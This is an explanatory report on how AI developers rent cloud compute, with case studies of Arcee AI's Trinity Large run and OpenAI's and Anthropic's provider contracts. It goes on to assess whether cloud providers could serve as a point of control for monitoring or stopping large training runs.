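# Renting cloud computers to train large AI models, and what it means for controlling compute

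## Renting computers to train AI models

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over a network. A cloud provider fills data centers with computers and charges customers for the time they use. Customers never touch the hardware and may be on another continent. AI developers have become some of the largest customers, because training a large model takes more compute than most of them could buy. Compute means the processing power used to train or run AI models, and also the chips that supply it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI development takes place on rented chips.

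When a developer rents computers to train an AI model, the cloud provider knows at least who pays the bill, can count the machines the customer uses, and can refuse the customer or switch the machines off. Some governments and researchers therefore want cloud providers to help control who trains powerful AI models, much as banks already help enforce anti-money-laundering laws. How well that could work depends a good deal on practical matters, starting with what a training run uses.

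### What a training run needs

A large AI model is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, the developer feeds it text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Over trillions of tokens, this takes more arithmetic than one chip could finish in centuries.

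Developers split the work of training a large model among thousands of AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia, such as the H100 and the newer B200. The chips need very fast links because they have to combine their results after every step, and a slow connection leaves all of them idle. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted in *Governing Through the Cloud* that, with current technology, the chips for a large training run must also be in one place. Developers also need storage for the training text and for saved copies of the half-trained model, from which the run can restart when a machine fails. Large clusters also need a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a size that Amazon had announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

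In September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* described a relatively small order. The buyer wanted to train a model of 300 billion parameters and asked for 16 servers, each with eight H200 chips and eight 400-gigabit-per-second network cards, along with fast drives, spare power supplies and round-the-clock maintenance. The buyer named no price, and most of the specification concerned stability.

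Large training runs need stable access to machines for weeks or months, and uninterrupted use costs extra. In November 2026, the European cloud company Nebius listed H100 chips in its *AI Cloud pricing* from $0.79 an hour if it could take the chip back at any time, and at $4.50 an hour if the customer could keep the chip for as long as they paid.

### Counting the arithmetic

Developers measure a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

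training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, another 4. (Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and then only that fraction counts.)

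By the formula, training a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but chips are often idle while they wait for data, so this example assumes 40 percent of that speed. The run then takes 120 million chip-seconds, or about 33,000 chip-hours. At Nebius' price of $4.50 an hour per chip, it would cost about $150,000, and on 128 chips it would last about eleven days.

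The order for 128 H200s looks somewhat doubtful by the same arithmetic. H200s compute at the same speed as H100s and differ mainly in memory. If all 300 billion parameters were active, training on a trillion tokens would take that cluster more than a year. The buyer presumably planned to train a sparser model or use less text.

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) cites a US executive order of October 2023 that set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold above what any developer had used until then. A training run of that size would need about 69 million H100-hours. It would cost a little over $300 million at the Nebius list price and take 20,000 chips nearly five months.

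FLOP measures work done. US export controls measure the power of the chip itself by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. It performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast, which gives the same TPP (2,000 × 8), so a manufacturer cannot change the rating by quoting the speed in another format. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, or about 16 million for a thousand H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, uses TPP to decide which chips need a license.

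### Who holds the chips and who knows the user

Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. The provider holds the chips and deals directly with the developer, so it has the developer's name, a payment record and a log of chip-hours, though it does not normally look at the developer's code or data. Large AI laboratories often rent "bare metal", meaning machines without the provider's usual software, because their engineers can get more out of the hardware themselves. IaaS sellers fall into two groups. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the largest general cloud providers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that rent out mainly AI chips.

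A developer can also lease floor space, or a whole data center, and install its own chips. The landlord supplies the building, power and cooling. It knows its tenant and can read the electricity meter, but the tenant holds the chips, and the landlord has no practical control over what they compute. If the tenant is a cloud provider, the landlord may not know who the end user is.

Resellers can also make it harder to identify who is using the chips. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, a survey of the rental market from spring 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis described a common structure in which a hyperscaler contracts for capacity from a neocloud, which holds the chips, and sells that capacity on to an AI laboratory. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply against the hyperscaler's credit rating, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. SemiAnalysis had also heard of renters who divided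 up their clusters and sublet them. In a chain like that, the company able to shut off the chips may know only the next company along, and it learns who the end user is only if the companies in between pass the name back.

The last arrangement is to use a finished model through an interface, as when people type into a chatbot or connect their own software to one. The company that runs the model owns or rents the chips and manages the user's account. The user gets answers from a model someone else trained, but doesn't get a general-purpose computer to train another on. Heim, Fist and colleagues excluded such services from their definition of a compute provider for roughly this reason.

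### Why developers rent, and what they sign

The first reason to rent is cost. Sastry and colleagues write that building a large data center can cost up to several billion dollars and involves a complicated process to secure permits and power. Few AI developers could match what the hyperscalers spend. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026) put Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at $200 billion and Google's at $175 billion to $185 billion. A provider can spread that expense over many customers and buy power, land and cooling in bulk. A developer that rents also avoids years of construction and can start as soon as a cluster is available.

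Available GPU clusters were hard to find in 2026. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Nebius then raised its on-demand prices by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Scarcity favors renting, because the big providers are among the first to get new chips, but it also gives those providers a strong bargaining position with their customers.

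Providers have been asking for longer commitments. Most of the market by value consists of privately negotiated contracts, which SemiAnalysis sorted by length. Rentals of under three months are largely leftover capacity. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. The leading laboratories reserve capacity for four or five years, in blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts (about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips), and have a say in the cluster's design. Customers also pay part of the price in advance. According to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*, start-ups said in September 2026 that providers that once would have accepted a one-year reservation increasingly wanted three years, with 30 to 40 percent up front. Channel Dive reported that a single provider added $6.5 billion of orders from OpenAI to its books in September 2025.

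Renting 24,000 chips involves months of negotiation, a credit check and engineers from both companies, so the provider gets to know its customer fairly well even without a law requiring it to ask. Smaller clusters can be rented with less contact. In July 2026 Verda, another provider, let customers start up to 144 linked GPUs from a web page, by the hour and with no minimum. Long contracts also make it expensive to cut a customer off, since the provider gives up years of revenue and may have borrowed against it.

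### The main providers

Amazon held 26 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The market totaled $167.7 billion that quarter, 55 percent more than a year before. The next largest providers were Oracle and Alibaba with 4 percent each, SpaceX (which has absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI) with 3 percent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2 percent each, according to Synergy's figures in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

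The figures are a poor guide to who hosts AI training because they cover all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary websites and company databases. Synergy attributed only about a third of the total to AI. If nearly all of CoreWeave's revenue comes from AI, its 2 percent of the whole market would be about 6 percent of the AI part. Synergy also counted sales of finished models through an interface, which is why Anthropic appears among the providers even though it is a large customer of other companies' data centers.

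The combined market share of the three largest cloud providers has fallen slightly. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 61 percent a year later. Amazon's share fell three points over the year, while Google's rose three. Neoclouds account for part of the change, and ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) reported that nine of them ranked among the 40 largest cloud providers by the second quarter of 2026. A rule that covered only the three largest companies would still reach most of the market, but it would miss several firms that specialise in computers for training AI models.

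### Compute as a point of control

The general case for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They observed that an AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy for almost nothing once it has been published. As an example, they cited the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argued that four properties make them easier to govern.

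Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. Compute is excludable because two people cannot use the same processing power at once, and whoever has the chip can disconnect everyone else. It is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. Finally, few firms supply it. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs when the source paper was written. The cloud market is much less concentrated, so the argument from few suppliers is weaker for cloud providers than for chip makers.

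A government could use these properties to find out who is training what, steer compute toward projects it favors, or stop projects that break the rules. The authors disagreed about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable. The dangers they list include leaks of personal and commercial secrets and too much power for whoever controls the compute.

Some also doubt that controlling compute would work, because algorithms improve and reaching any given level of ability takes less and less compute. A threshold that catches only the leading laboratories today will later miss models as capable as theirs are now. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield thought that how much this matters depends on the danger. If the danger lies in whichever models are the most capable at the time, controlling compute remains useful for as long as bigger runs produce better models, because only a few developers can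 afford the biggest runs. If the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, controlling compute does little more than delay it.

Specialised models are a harder case. The same three authors gave the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than any human can but took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The 144 linked chips that Verda rented out from a web page would do more than that in a month at 40 percent of full speed. With H200s, that month would cost about $670,000. Any rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

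### Renting compared with selling

Export controls apply when a chip is sold or shipped. After that, the seller has little control over it. The buyer can use the chip for a different purpose, or pass it on to a country that is not allowed to have it, which export officials call diversion, and the seller will probably never find out. Aerial images can locate a data center, but they do not show which models run inside it, as Sastry and colleagues pointed out, so somebody has to ask the operator.

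A cloud provider owns and operates the chips it rents out. It can rent a few hundred to a university and decline to rent twenty thousand to a company that will not name its owners. It has usage records for billing. If it learns something new about a customer, or the law changes, it can end the customer's access the same day. For these reasons, Heim, Fist and colleagues described compute providers as a more precise and adaptable means of control than restrictions on chip exports.

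A cloud provider can stop a training run by withdrawing access, but a customer that has already downloaded the finished parameters can run the model elsewhere, on far fewer chips than training required. Provider checks are also much less useful when the provider and the developer are the same company, as when Google trains a model in its own data centers, because no outside party is involved. Heim, Fist and colleagues wanted the same rules to cover such internal use. They also expected developers to move to countries with looser oversight unless many governments adopted similar requirements.

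Renting can even weaken controls on chip sales. A developer that is not allowed to buy an advanced chip can sometimes remotely use the same chip in a data center in a third country, without anyone exporting anything to the developer. BIS issued a rule on this kind of remote access in November 2026.

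## A start-up and a frontier laboratory that trained on rented machines

US export controls do not keep advanced chips from American companies, so for an American developer, renting them is mostly a commercial matter. Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up with about 30 employees, rented 2,048 of these chips for a training run that lasted about a month. OpenAI has promised its providers more than $730 billion. The two companies are near opposite ends of the size range for developers of large language models, and the power their providers have over them differs widely too.

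### Arcee AI's Trinity Large

Arcee makes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its largest, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token, which makes training much cheaper than using them all (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*).

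Arcee first trained two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, partly to test its methods. It started Nano on 256 chips and Mini on 64, and later moved each to a cluster of 512. A developer that had bought only 64 chips could not have moved to the larger cluster.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chips | FLOP by the standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 512 H200s | 6 × 10²² |
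| Trinity Mini | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 512 H200s | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 2,048 B300s | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from most of its text, took 33 days for Trinity Large. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that it would probably have taken two to three months on Nvidia's previous generation of chips, and that competitors would have released new models by then. So Arcee had a strong reason to want the newest chips, and renting was the quick way to get them.

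### What the bill could have shown

Training Trinity Large took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.3% of the 10²⁶ operations that the US executive order of 2023 set as its reporting threshold. But a provider would normally have to estimate that total from its usage log, which would record 2,048 chips running for 33 days, or 1.6 million chip-hours.

That calculation would have overestimated Arcee's run. If the B300 is about twice as fast as the previous generation, as VentureBeat reported, it can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the provider had assumed that the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed, it would have estimated the run at 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three and a half times too high. By the formula, Arcee's chips did useful arithmetic at only about 11 percent of full speed.

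The formula leaves out some of the work, such as comparing each token with the ones before it, so the true percentage was somewhat higher. Models with many experts also spend a lot of time passing data between chips. The machines were also brand new, and Sirovatka and colleagues dealt with intermittent chip faults, which new firmware gradually reduced, and with versions of their training software that ran slowly on the B300. They kept spare servers ready and set an alarm to go off if three minutes passed without a completed training step.

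Chip-hours are more useful for setting an upper limit on compute. Even if every chip had run at full speed for all 33 days, the total would have been about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, it would have been about a quarter. The provider could therefore have used its billing records to rule out a run that large, without inspecting Arcee's workload.

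The cost is less certain. VentureBeat reported that Arcee committed $20 million to the single 33-day run, out of just under $50 million it had raised. According to *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch*, the $20 million paid for all the Trinity models over six months. The second account is more plausible, because $20 million for the run's 1.6 million chip-hours would be more than $12 an hour per chip, nearly three times what Nebius charged for an uninterrupted H100 in November 2026. At an assumed $5 an hour, the run would have cost about $8 million.

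### The owner, the reseller and the developer

Arcee got its machines through Prime Intellect, a company that gathers GPUs from other providers and offers them for training. Sirovatka and colleagues describe the clusters as "managed by Prime Intellect", and Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the model's download page, lists Prime Intellect as "compute partner". It is not clear from either description who owned the B300s.

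Prime Intellect probably rented the B300 systems on which Trinity Large was pre-trained. Sacra's *Prime Intellect enables multi-provider inference* describes the company as an aggregator of GPUs, and it certainly rented chips for the preparatory work. In *Prime Intellect*, an account of a customer's project, Nebius wrote that the company had used a cluster of Nebius's GB200 chips for experiments that led to Trinity Large, and that the pre-training then took place on B300 systems. Nebius did not say in that passage that the B300 systems were its own.

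If the chips had a separate owner, that owner needed to know only that Prime Intellect would pay, how many chips it wanted, for how long, and with what network. The owner had no commercial need to know that Arcee existed. Arcee needed to know that the chips worked and who would fix them.

Prime Intellect knew far more about the training run than either role required. Seven of its people are named authors of the technical report, including the first two, and they helped to write the training software. They would have known the size of the model, the amount of text and how far the run had got on any given day. Resellers usually make it harder to see who is using a cluster, but this one knew more than any other company in the chain except Arcee, because the two worked together unusually closely. A reseller that only divided up a cluster and sublet it would have known little more than the customer's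 name and payment method.

A fourth company, DatologyAI, prepared the training text. It used language models to write more than 8 trillion tokens of it, mostly by rephrasing web pages, which also takes a good deal of compute. Its software can spread such work over clusters with different kinds of GPU. Anyone adding up all the compute behind Trinity Large would have had to ask at least Prime Intellect, Nebius, DatologyAI and whoever owned the B300s.

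### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI began with a single large provider, Microsoft, and trained and sold its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies had an exclusive partnership for most of the next seven years, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The AI Track's *Microsoft and OpenAI End Exclusive Cloud Deal* puts Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion.

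By 2025 Microsoft no longer had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's computing, only a right of first refusal, which let it claim new cloud business before OpenAI took it elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right late in the year, when OpenAI became a for-profit company (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In return, Microsoft got a stake of about 27 percent in the restructured company, worth $135 billion according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

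Microsoft still had exclusive rights over the sale of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that was to make Amazon's cloud the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business customers. Marketing Edge, citing Reuters, described a legal conflict between Amazon's exclusive right and Microsoft's contract. According to index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses.

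The two companies settled the matter on April 27, 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models until 2032. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a cap. Azure remains the "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products will launch there first unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them. index.vn pointed out that the companies did not define "first", which could mean a period of exclusivity or just a launch on the same day as other clouds.

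### OpenAI's providers in late 2026

By December 2026 OpenAI had spread its commitments over five main suppliers. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German stock-market analysis, compares each commitment with the supplier's order backlog, which is the work that customers have signed for but the supplier has not yet delivered.

| Provider | OpenAI's commitment, in billions of dollars | Largest possible share of the provider's backlog |
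|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 300 | 45% |
| Microsoft | 250 | 37% |
| Amazon | 138 | 24% |
| CoreWeave | 22 | 17% |
| Cerebras | 20 | not calculated |

Many of these sums are upper limits, and the shares assume that OpenAI has not yet used up any of its contracts. The Amazon figure combines a $38 billion contract with a later $100 billion extension, and the CoreWeave figure combines three contracts. Cerebras is a small maker of AI chips that also sells computing time. Its contract runs to 2028 and is worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue.

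Oracle's contract runs for about five years from 2027 and covers data centers with up to 4.5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI already trains on Oracle's machines. Oracle told investors that one of OpenAI's Astra models had been trained at its campus in Abilene, Texas, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026). Oracle expects to fund the expansion partly through advance payments from customers and equipment that customers supply. A customer that brings its own chips to an Oracle data center is more like a tenant than a renter of computers, so we cannot always infer who owns the hardware from the size of a cloud contract.

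AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) had counted $1.57 trillion in signed AI compute contracts by mid-November, and OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about 89 percent of that total. Nobody needs a customer check to identify either company. It is harder to determine what the providers know about the two companies' plans and whether the providers could refuse them anything.

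### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has published more about its contracts than OpenAI has because it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists its minimum commitments in November 2026 as $121.3 billion to Google up to July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon up to April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft up to June 2033. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave the Amazon and Microsoft contracts early if the provider commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and AIStockWire reports the same right in the Google contract. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. OpenAI has promised more money in total, but it started with one exclusive cloud provider and gradually ended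 that exclusivity, whereas Anthropic has divided its business between rival providers with none in control. In April 2026 Anthropic called Amazon's cloud its "primary" provider for training, yet the minimum it owes to Google is larger and falls due over a shorter period.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the country's two competition authorities, began looking into three such partnerships in January 2024: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It used its 6(b) power, which lets it order companies to hand over information without accusing them of anything. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

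The FTC reported that the three providers had by then invested more than $20 billion, and each also developed its own AI models. In return for the investment, they received equity and rights to a share of revenue. The developers committed to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud, so much of the money was due to return to the providers as sales.

Anthropic's commitments to Amazon have since grown far larger than Amazon's investment in it. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, while Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion for computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. When the two companies announced their deal in April, Amazon invested $5 billion at once and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars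 with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported. Most of the money for these contracts will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

The FTC's staff also found that the partnerships gave providers "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" (quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships*, 2025). The extent of these rights varied between partnerships. The staff worried that partnerships could harm competition by affecting other companies' access to compute and skilled engineers. Partnerships could also make it more expensive for a developer to change providers, because of contract terms and the need to adapt its software. Another concern was that they gave the provider sensitive technical and business information that its competitors could not get. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told the press that such deals could "create lock-in",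 PYMNTS reported.

The staff had seen contracts that outsiders could not read, so their report is the best evidence of what those contracts contained. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the views are theirs rather than the Commission's. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's commentary, called the report's significance uncertain after the change of administration. The Microsoft contract that the staff studied has since changed twice, becoming less exclusive each time.

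### What the contracts let a provider see

Anthropic told prospective investors that its cloud providers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs and use this to compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The warning is plausible because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so a provider that sees the order has a fair idea of how fast Anthropic expects to grow and roughly when it could train a larger model.

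Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Those sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Because the providers handle the billing, they have what Anthropic calls "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", which is much more than they would learn from renting out machines alone.

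All of this is commercial information, which reveals little about what a training run is for or how dangerous the resulting model might be. Even breaking down compute by purpose is difficult, because Anthropic uses a single pool for research, training and serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A provider that saw thousands of busy chips could not tell from that alone whether Anthropic was training a new model or using an old one.

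Microsoft is in a different position with OpenAI because its license lets it examine and use the models. But it got the license as an investor and partner, and would have it even if OpenAI trained everything on Oracle's machines in Abilene, Texas. Oracle can measure the power and count the chips there, but Microsoft might well be better able to tell a government what OpenAI had built.

### What the contracts let a provider stop

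The published terms mostly cover how a customer can end a contract. Anthropic's contracts with the three big clouds are "non-cancelable", which mainly means that Anthropic must keep paying. OpenAI has made no public filing of its own, so its cancellation terms are largely unknown. AIStockWire found none disclosed for most of OpenAI's contracts.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the clearest example of a provider that can end a contract early. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through xAI, is renting it up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Either company may cancel with 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a May post in which Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Under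 the terms SpaceX described in June, either company could have given notice from about August 2026, so the two have since postponed that date by several months.

Anthropic's payments under this contract will reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected for December 2026. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's largest single source of rented computing may thus be the one that a competitor can withdraw most easily, and replacements may not be ready in time. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's other commitments either could be terminated or depended on financing, buildings or approvals that suppliers had yet to secure, and that Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027.

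SpaceX therefore has bargaining power, but a 90-day notice would be a poor way to stop a dangerous training run, because the run could finish first. Arcee's run took less than half that time. Colossus 1, the first data center that Anthropic rented from SpaceX, contains more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 percent of full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A provider that wanted to stop such a run would have to switch off the machines first and argue about the contract later, unless it could cite a breach or a legal order.

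### Pressure over the next contract

A provider can also pressure a developer without cutting off its access, by supplying additional computing capacity slowly or charging a high price for it. Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud providers might "prioritize their own compute needs". RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) went further, saying that Anthropic was struggling to get capacity because Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor. The article relied on reports about a leaked version of the filing.

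This kind of leverage probably exists, but the evidence that providers have used it against Anthropic is thin. Companies list anything that could conceivably go wrong in the risk section of a prospectus. Compute was also scarce for everyone in 2026, and a provider that has sold out can't supply more to anyone, whether partner or competitor. Microsoft itself was waiting for overdue GPU capacity that it had rented from other companies.

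Google and Microsoft also agreed to sell more to Anthropic, a competitor, while they were supposedly holding back. In a September draft, Anthropic's minimum commitment was $111.1 billion to Google and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. By November 2 the figures had risen to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion.

### Providers that depend on their customers

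Oracle could in theory refuse to serve OpenAI, but it would risk losing up to 45 percent of its backlog while it has about $167 billion in debts and leases and a credit rating one step above junk. On December 4, 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20 percent below its plan, Oracle's shares fell 9.4 percent, CoreWeave's 12.2 percent and Cerebras' 17.7 percent. Investors plainly thought these companies needed OpenAI's money.

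They also had reason to doubt that OpenAI could pay in full. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue at the reported rate. If a customer that size falls behind on payments, the provider must either renegotiate or find another customer for several gigawatts of data centers. Microsoft can bear a dispute much better than Oracle can, and Cerebras can hardly bear one. OpenAI has even lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares.

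OpenAI's history with Microsoft is perhaps the best test of the claim that a provider has leverage over a customer that depends on it. For years Microsoft had exclusivity, a large stake and a license to the technology. It used that position to get $250 billion of orders, a share of revenue and continued access to the models, but it did not keep OpenAI from going to its competitors. When the Amazon deal clashed with its rights in 2026, Microsoft accepted new terms. Its leverage was worth a lot of money, but it weakened as other companies became able to build large clusters and were eager to sell them.

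Arcee had no such options. It had raised less than $50 million, was racing other developers, and needed one particular type of new chip. If Prime Intellect or the owner of the chips had withdrawn halfway through, Arcee would have had to find another 2,048 B300s to restart from its last saved copy. A provider also loses little by refusing a small customer, because it can easily find another. Checks by cloud providers are therefore likely to work best on companies like Arcee, but the largest developers train the models that worry governments most.

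### Investors and competitors as gatekeepers

Some proposals would require cloud providers to check large customers and report on them. The providers that would check Anthropic and OpenAI have other interests at stake.

A cloud provider that has invested in a customer has a reason to ignore dangerous training. Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of Anthropic and holds $6.2 billion of notes that it can convert into shares. If Amazon reported that Anthropic was training something dangerous, it would damage its own investment and one of its largest cloud contracts. It would also lose sales, because it earns fees on the Anthropic models it offers to its customers.

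A cloud provider that competes with its customers has the opposite temptation. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop models, and each could delay or refuse a customer for commercial reasons and claim to be acting out of caution. An outsider would have trouble telling which was the real reason, particularly if the contract and the evidence were secret. The same company often has both motives, but they do not cancel out. Amazon might be lenient toward Anthropic and strict with a start-up in which it has no stake.

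Better checks would also worsen one of the problems that the FTC's staff identified. To judge a training run, a provider would need to know the model's size, its purpose and perhaps the schedule, which are the facts a developer would least like to give a competitor. If the developer sent them to a government agency instead, the provider could confirm the chip-hours without learning the rest. The agency would have to keep commercial secrets, but it would not be competing with the developer.

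An investor can own part of a developer without having a say in what it trains. The shares that Anthropic reserves mainly for "strategic business partners" carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon's influence over Anthropic must come mostly from its contracts and the prospect of further investment.

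### Work spread over several clouds

Developers use several clouds to depend less on any one of them. Using several takes a lot of work, because Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and the GPUs from Nvidia and AMD need different software. Anthropic has built a system that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip at one provider or another, and told investors that this had taken "years of significant investment". A developer with such a system can move some of its work if a provider raises prices or fails to deliver, but it still owes the minimum payments, so it cannot easily shift its spending.

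This division makes a developer's total computing harder to monitor than any single large run. Chips in a large run still need to be close together, so most of the run's arithmetic should appear in one provider's records, as it presumably did in Oracle's at Abilene. The rest of a developer's work is easier to spread across providers. Amazon may see experiments and Google the pre-training, while SpaceX sees later rounds of training or only ordinary customer use. None of them could calculate the developer's total from its own bills, so someone would have to find out which providers the developer used and collect the figures from all of them.

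OpenAI also has three-quarters of its commitments with just two of its providers, Oracle and Microsoft, so losing either one would still hurt it badly.

Both Anthropic and Arcee intend to rely less on clouds. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years to lease computing in data centers that partners will power and manage. It expects such arrangements to provide a growing share of its compute. Arcee plans its own "AI factory", according to NVIDIA. If these plans succeed, fewer of the two developers' suppliers will also be their competitors, and the big clouds will know less about what they train.

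## The proposal to make cloud providers check and record large training runs

Cloud providers identify their large customers mainly to make sure they get paid. In 2023, no US law required them to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, and a Chinese company that could not buy those chips could still use them over a network. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government close this gap with know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those in banking. A bank must establish who a client is and who owns it, monitor the account, and report suspicious activity.

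Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. They expected that under a ban, US providers would lose business while China built up its own capacity or found access elsewhere, beyond US oversight.

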